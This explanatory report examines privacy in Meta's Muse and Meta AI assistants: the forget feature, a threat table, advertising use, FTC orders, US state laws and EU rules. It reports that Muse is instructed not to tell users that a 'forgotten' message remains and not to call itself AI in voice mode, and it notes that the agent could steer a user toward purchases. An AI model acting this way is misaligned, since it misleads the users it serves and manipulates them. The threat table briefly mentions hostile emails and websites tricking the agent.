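Meta presents telling Muse to forget something as a form of control, but the message in which the user mentioned it may remain. TIME found that Meta instructs Muse not to point this out, and not to present the remaining message as something it "failed to erase".

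Meta may only have wanted to spare people a confusing disclaimer, since the message is still in the chat, where the user can see it. However, the Meta AI app gave Fowler that warning in 2025, so Meta knew how to explain this and told the newer agent not to.

Encryption would not fix this problem, because the problem is what Muse tells its own user. Nor would it address Meta's instructions on how Muse should present itself. Meta tells Muse, "You are not a chatbot," and "You are becoming someone," and says it must never refer to itself as AI in voice mode. People may confide more in something that sounds like a friend, wherever Meta stores the conversation.

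Meta's general reply was that Muse remembers what matters to users, "including information about others that you choose to share". That description fits a chat in which Ana mentions Ben better than it fits her inbox. When she connects her email, she shares years of other people's messages at once, without choosing which facts about them to share.

Meta can also say that it hid none of this. Singleton wrote on X that the company wants people to be able to see the files Muse writes, and users can open them in Muse's file browser. Reporters could check the instructions partly because Meta had left them readable. TIME doubted that most users know about the files. Still, Ana can read what Muse has written about Ben, while she can't see what Instagram has inferred about either of them.

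### Which threats remain

The table lists the threats separately because a protection against one may do nothing about another. The third column is based on the assumption that Confidential VM works as Meta has promised.

| Threat | Protection in Muse at launch | What Confidential VM would add | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other users | A separate virtual machine for each person | Encrypted data, even if somebody broke in from another machine | Flaws that nobody has found yet |
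| Outsiders who send hostile emails or set up hostile websites | The container, hidden credentials and Sentinel | Little, since Muse would still have to read the material | Successful tricks and careless approvals |
| Meta's staff | Company policy | A key that only the user holds | Full reliance on policy until it ships; hardware and software flaws afterwards |
| Use for advertising | Meta's promise not to share the data | A technical barrier behind the promise | Data that Meta already has from Instagram and Facebook |
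| Use for training | An opt-out | Probably a technical barrier here too | Users who leave the default setting on |
| Lessons sent to Meta | Muse removes identifying details | Undisclosed | Details that Muse fails to remove |
| Muse's profile of its user | Readable files and "forget" requests | Nothing | Unwanted inferences and effective nudges |
| Pages about other people | Separate machines, so the pages are not pooled | Meta could no longer read them | The people described can't see, correct or delete them |

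Meta protects best against the threats near the top, in which somebody reads data they should not. Encryption with the user's own key would also address much of the worry about Meta's staff and its advertising business, but it would do much less about the agent's own behavior. Meta writes the instructions that run inside the sealed machine, so Muse could use a private profile to steer Ana toward a $48 kit without anyone at Meta seeing the profile. Auditors could help if they checked those instructions as well as the isolation and encryption.

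### Meta AI has fewer protections

Some of Muse's safeguards do not apply to Meta AI in Facebook, Instagram or its own app, as Fried reported. Ana's question about a present for Ben stays out of Meta's advertising systems if she asks Muse, according to the company, but not if she types it into an ordinary Meta AI chat, even though Muse Spark might write both answers.

The difference affects many people, since the number of monthly users Meta has claimed for Meta AI is about 100 times the number of accounts Muse had in October. Incognito Chat reduces the difference for people who remember to use it. Fried reported that incognito chats and private processing have spread from WhatsApp to other Meta apps.

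Meta is also preparing private processing for its AI glasses. Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, told Fried that this "doesn't solve the problem of pushing embedded surveillance systems out into the world". If Ana uses the glasses to record Ben at his birthday dinner, encryption may keep Meta from seeing the video, but it doesn't stop her from recording him.

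## What the law allows

Whether Ben can do anything about the video, or the page Muse keeps on him, depends a good deal on where he lives. In the United States, a company may generally use personal data as it likes unless a specific law forbids the use or the company has misled people about it. In the European Union, a company needs a legal reason for each use before it starts. Meta may therefore be allowed to use a saved reel to suggest products to someone in Chicago without asking, but have to ask first if that person lives in Cologne.

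### Deception and unfairness

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so in privacy cases the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mostly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in most kinds of business. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

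Meta's use of chats to choose advertisements would be hard to attack as deceptive, because Meta announced it in advance. In an unfairness case, Meta could reply that people can avoid the practice by using Incognito Chat or by not talking to Meta AI. The FTC would also have to show a substantial injury, and an unwelcome advertisement for an ordinary product is probably not one.

Section 5 is more useful when a company breaks a promise. No federal law made Meta promise to keep Muse conversations away from its advertising systems, but if it broke that promise, the FTC could sue it for deception. The FTC made a very similar claim in a 2019 complaint, alleging that Facebook had misrepresented how it would use phone numbers people provided for a security feature. Facebook had also used the numbers for advertising.

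Meta has obligations that most of its competitors lack. In 2012 it settled allegations that its privacy settings were deceptive. The resulting order, as quoted by the US Department of Justice, barred it from misrepresenting "the extent to which a consumer can control the privacy" of their information. The FTC later accused Meta of breaking that order, and a federal court approved a $5 billion settlement in April 2020, according to the FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order*.

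Under the 2020 order, Meta must conduct a privacy review of every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it, and document its decisions. The FTC (2019) noted that this covers Instagram and WhatsApp. Zuckerberg and other executives must also certify every quarter and every year that the company is complying, as Facebook's *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020) explained.

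The FTC's order requires privacy reviews, so Meta should have a written one for putting Muse Spark into Meta AI and another for using chats for advertising. Those documents might show how much account data reaches the model. Users can't demand them, but the FTC can, with the tools that parties to a lawsuit use to get evidence. The order doesn't dictate a review's result, so Meta could note that divorce is not on its list of excluded topics and go ahead anyway.

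EPIC and 35 other groups asked the FTC to stop Meta from using chats for advertising, but Meta's policy change took effect on schedule. In September 2025, the FTC had ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how their companion chatbots work, including what they do with personal information from conversations. The FTC issued the orders as part of a study and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

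### The dispute over changing the order

In May 2023 the FTC voted 3–0 to begin a proceeding that could tighten the 2020 order. *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors' Data* (2023), a law firm's critical summary, explains that the proposed changes would bar Meta from using information from people under 18 to target advertisements or train its models. Meta would also have to wait to release any new or modified product until an assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy program complied with the order. If this second requirement had been in force in April 2026, Meta would have needed that confirmation before launching Muse Spark.

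Meta disputes the FTC's allegations, some of which concern Messenger Kids, its messaging app for children. In its written response, Meta called the app's problems "technical errors" and said it had disclosed them. Its main objection is that the FTC has no power to change the order as proposed. Meta's lawyer argued at a hearing that even if every allegation were true, the agency "cannot reopen and modify the order" in that way (FTC, 2024).

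The FTC says that when Facebook agreed to the 2012 order, it accepted that the order could be changed like any other. Government lawyers added in April 2026 that Meta had negotiated the 2020 settlement under a law that allows such changes, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026).

Both sides have a point. A company that pays $5 billion to end a case can reasonably expect it to be over. But Meta had no AI assistant in 2020, and an order that nobody can update will gradually become less relevant to the company's products.

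By April 2026, the courts had not settled whether the FTC could reopen its privacy order against Meta. A judge had refused to stop the FTC (The Record, *Meta loses court bid seeking to stop FTC from reopening privacy order*), but an appeals court later revived Meta's challenge and sent it back to a lower court. Yuan and Swift (2026), in *US FTC fights Meta's fresh attempt to stop reopening of $5bn privacy*, reported that the FTC proceeding could still end in a ban on using minors' data to train AI. Ana is an adult, so the assessor's check would matter more to her than that ban.

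### The $17 billion settlement of August 2026

In *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger than the second*, Hong (2026) compared a new agreement between Meta and US states with earlier privacy settlements by technology companies. The next largest was the $1.4 billion that Meta agreed to pay Texas in 2024 over biometric data. The new agreement was mainly about children's safety, as the article explained, although the headline called it a privacy settlement.

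According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the states accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook in ways that drove compulsive use by children and teenagers, and of misleading families about the risks. The lawsuit included one privacy claim, that Meta had illegally collected data from children under 13.

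A federal judge approved Meta's settlement in the social media addiction litigation on August 26, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026). Meta agreed to pay up to about $17 billion over ten years. It must give users under 18 a default limit of two hours a day, block overnight use unless a parent allows it, and offer them a feed that isn't personalized. It must also accept an independent auditor. None of the terms California listed is about Meta AI.

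A small part of the money does concern adults' privacy. *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement* (Kint, 2026) found that $459,293,017.80, less than 3% of the total, settles state claims over Cambridge Analytica. In return, the states gave up all claims related to that scandal, including any based on facts they don't yet know. That release should not stop them from suing over Meta AI.

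New Mexico pursued its own Cambridge Analytica case and won far more. A jury found in September 2026 that Facebook had broken the state's consumer protection law 43 million times, with a maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation. *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the judge reduced the total from $220 billion to $25 billion, or about $580 per violation. Interest at 15% adds $3.75 billion a year until Meta pays.

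The judge found that Facebook kept making public statements about users' control of their data after its staff realized it could not live up to them. According to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for violating consumer protection* (2026), Meta's lawyers called the state's evidence outdated and said that in five years New Mexico had found only one other data breach. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, called the lawsuit an attempt to "impose a tax on speech". The company plans to appeal.

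If the judgment survives, breaking promises about control will become much riskier. At $580 each, one broken promise to the 10 million people with Muse accounts would cost $5.8 billion, although no single state has that many of them. The judgment doesn't stop companies from collecting data, and they can reduce their risk from such a case by promising less.

### Health questions and state privacy laws

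The privacy rules in HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, apply to health plans, most doctors and hospitals, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and contractors that handle patient data for them. Many Americans assume that HIPAA protects all medical information, but it doesn't cover what someone tells Meta AI about a lump, because Meta is neither a doctor nor a contractor working for one. The physicians who helped Meta improve its health answers don't change this. If a hospital hired a company to run a chatbot for its patients, HIPAA probably would apply.

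Other laws fill part of the gap. Under Washington State's My Health My Data Act, a company needs consent to process health data unless it needs the data to provide something the person asked for. The law also covers what a company infers about someone's health from other information. Meta AI could process a question about insulin in order to answer it, but Meta would arguably need separate consent to use the question to fill that person's feed with diabetes videos. In August 2025, a San Francisco jury found Meta liable under California's wiretapping law for collecting data that women had entered in Flo, a period-tracking app.

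About 20 states have general privacy laws. Most let people see and delete their data and opt out of its sale or of targeted advertising. But under the laws of Virginia and many other states, targeted advertising doesn't include advertisements based on what somebody did on the company's own apps. So a person could opt out and still see advertisements based on their chats with Meta AI.

California's law is less clear on this point. It lets people stop a company from sharing their data with third parties for ads targeted by their activity on other businesses' services or on services with a different brand. Instagram and Meta AI have different brands but the same owner, so Meta could argue that it shares nothing with a third party. The law also excludes most information that people have made public themselves, so it largely doesn't cover public posts.

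Maryland comes closest to the data minimization that Kraczon and Sherman want. Since October 2025, its law has limited companies to collecting what is reasonably necessary and proportionate for a product the consumer requested. Meta could still try to justify collecting more data by describing the product broadly, as an assistant that knows its user well.

### Consent and legitimate interest in Europe

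The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists six legal grounds for using personal data. The dispute over Meta's AI is mostly about two of them.

**Consent** must be informed, specific and freely given, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Silence or a pre-ticked box doesn't count, so a company that relies on this ground needs people to opt in.

**Legitimate interest** lets a company use people's data without asking them if the company has a lawful purpose, it needs the data for that purpose, and their interests and rights don't outweigh that purpose. People's reasonable expectations count in this comparison. People can object afterwards, so this ground is close to an opt-out.

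The EU's Court of Justice has already limited Meta's use of personal data for advertising. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it ruled that Meta could not rely on legitimate interest to personalize advertisements without consent, and that people who refuse must be able to keep using an equivalent service, if necessary for a reasonable fee. In a 2024 case brought by the privacy activist Max Schrems, the court added that Meta may not use all the data it holds for advertising without limits on time or type of data. That ruling would be difficult to reconcile with Meta's practice of deciding "case by case" how long to keep information.

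Article 9 sets a stricter rule for sensitive data. It bans the use of data on subjects such as health, religion and sexual orientation, with a few exceptions, including explicit consent and information the person has clearly made public. The seven topics that Meta excludes from advertising follow this article closely, which probably explains why trade union membership is on Meta's list and debt isn't. But Meta's worldwide promise covers only advertisements, while Article 9 covers every use of the data.

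The 2023 ruling also set a high standard for when sensitive information counts as made public. People must have knowingly chosen, through their settings, to show it to an unlimited number of others. A public post about one's own depression might meet that standard, but watching or saving somebody else's video about depression would not.

### Training on Europeans' public posts

Meta's legal position is stronger on training. In June 2024, it paused its European training plans at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which is its lead privacy regulator in the EU because Meta's European headquarters is in Dublin. That December, Europe's privacy regulators jointly concluded that legitimate interest can justify training an AI model, depending on the circumstances. Meta then announced that it would train on adults' public posts and their conversations with Meta AI unless they objected.

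A consumer association from the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop Meta from training AI on users' public posts. The court refused on May 23, 2025. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training AI and no equally effective but less intrusive way to do it. The posts were already public, Meta would remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and users could object or make their posts private.

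The court also considered sensitive details about other people, such as a friend's illness mentioned in a public post. It held that the ban on using such details takes effect once the person they concern asks for them to be removed, an approach it borrowed from rulings on search engines. This is practical for Meta, but it helps Ben only if he knows that such a post exists.

The ruling was preliminary, and another court could reach a different conclusion after a full trial. In August 2025, a court in Schleswig rejected a similar request from a Dutch foundation because the matter was not urgent enough. It did not decide whether the training was lawful.

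Two days before the Cologne ruling, the Irish regulator said Meta had responded to its concerns with clearer notices, more time to object, an easier objection form and better filtering of the data. It did not formally approve the training, and it required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards were working. Meta started the training on May 27, according to PPC Land.

Schrems's organization, noyb, argues that Meta should ask people before training AI on their data. A survey it commissioned, which PPC Land cites, found that 7% of Meta's users wanted the training and 66% opposed it. That makes it harder for Meta to claim that it is balancing its own interests against its users' interests. But the survey doesn't show that the training surprised them, because people can dislike something they expected.

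In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that legitimate interest can cover AI development. The amendment would help Meta with training, but none of these decisions on training settles whether Meta AI may use a person's account to personalize its answers.

### The limit on combining data

For that use, Meta must also comply with the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest online platforms. Under Article 5(2), Meta needs consent to combine personal data from a service such as Instagram with data from its other services, or to use that personal data in another service it provides separately. If a user refuses, Meta may not ask again for the same purpose within a year.

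The Cologne court found no violation in the training because Meta's models would learn from a large mass of posts, without Meta linking a person's Facebook data to the same person's Instagram data. Personalization is different because its purpose is to combine what Meta knows about one person.

The Commission has enforced this article against Meta's advertising. From November 2023, Meta made Europeans choose between paying for a version without advertisements and accepting personalized ones. In April 2025 the Commission fined it €200 million for not offering a free version that used less data. Meta had introduced less personalized advertisements in November 2024. PPC Land reported that Meta's executives warned that further demands could produce "a materially worse user and advertiser experience". In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would give people a clearer choice from January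 2026.

### Where the December 2025 change applies

When Meta began using AI chats to choose posts and advertisements, it excluded some places that it did not name, though it hoped to include everywhere soon. Press reports at the time listed the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea as exceptions.

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU but is not subject to the Digital Markets Act. Meta's exclusion of the country therefore suggests that the company's main obstacle was the GDPR's rules on consent. South Korea also requires consent for many uses of personal data. In November 2024 its privacy regulator fined Meta about 21.6 billion won, roughly $15 million, for collecting sensitive information such as users' religion and political views and letting advertisers use it.

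Meta AI and Muse Spark may still be available where these exceptions apply. In April 2026, Meta planned to offer the upgraded assistant wherever the Meta AI app or website was already available, and Dutch and Irish WhatsApp users had Meta AI well before that. But the features most closely tied to personal data, such as shopping mode and the use of account information, started in North America. It is unconfirmed whether shopping mode has since reached the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

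Someone in Berlin may therefore have public posts in Meta's training data even though Meta doesn't use their conversations for advertising. The law is one reason for these differences, but companies also launch products at home first, so a missing feature may just not have launched there yet.

### A saved reel and a suggestion

Suppose Ana has saved a dozen Instagram reels about handmade bowls. When she asks the Meta AI app what to give Ben, it uses those reels to suggest a set of glazes. The table compares her legal position in the United States and the EU if Meta offered the same feature in both.

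| Question | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Does Meta need a legal ground to use the saved reels? | Generally no, if it hasn't misled her | Yes, under the GDPR |
| May it use Instagram data in the Meta AI app? | Generally yes | Probably only with her consent |
| Can she refuse and keep the assistant? | Most state laws don't give her that right | Yes, if the use depends on consent |
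| What if the reels are about depression? | Many states require consent; California lets her limit some uses | Explicit consent, in most cases |
| What if a seller pays for the suggestion? | Hiding the payment could be deceptive | Meta must disclose the payment, and she can object to the use of her data for marketing |

The second row is the most open to dispute. Meta could argue that its assistant is part of Instagram, at least when people use it there, so no data moves between services. That argument would be harder to make for the Meta AI app, which has its own name, profiles and website. Meta could avoid the dispute by showing a consent screen, and Ana might well agree if Meta explained that the reels would help the assistant find a better present.

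Neither EU nor US law would require Meta to recommend the best present to Ana. The GDPR regulates how Meta uses her data, and Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids misleading her, but neither imposes the duty of loyalty that some critics want.

Ben has more rights in Europe too. He could ask Meta for the personal data it holds about him, including what other people have typed about him, and ask it to correct or delete the data. In California he could ask to see the data, but his right to have it deleted covers only information that Meta collected from him, and the news of his divorce came from Ana. In both places, Meta would have to work out that he is the Ben in Ana's chat to find what she wrote, and that is the connection he would least want it to make.
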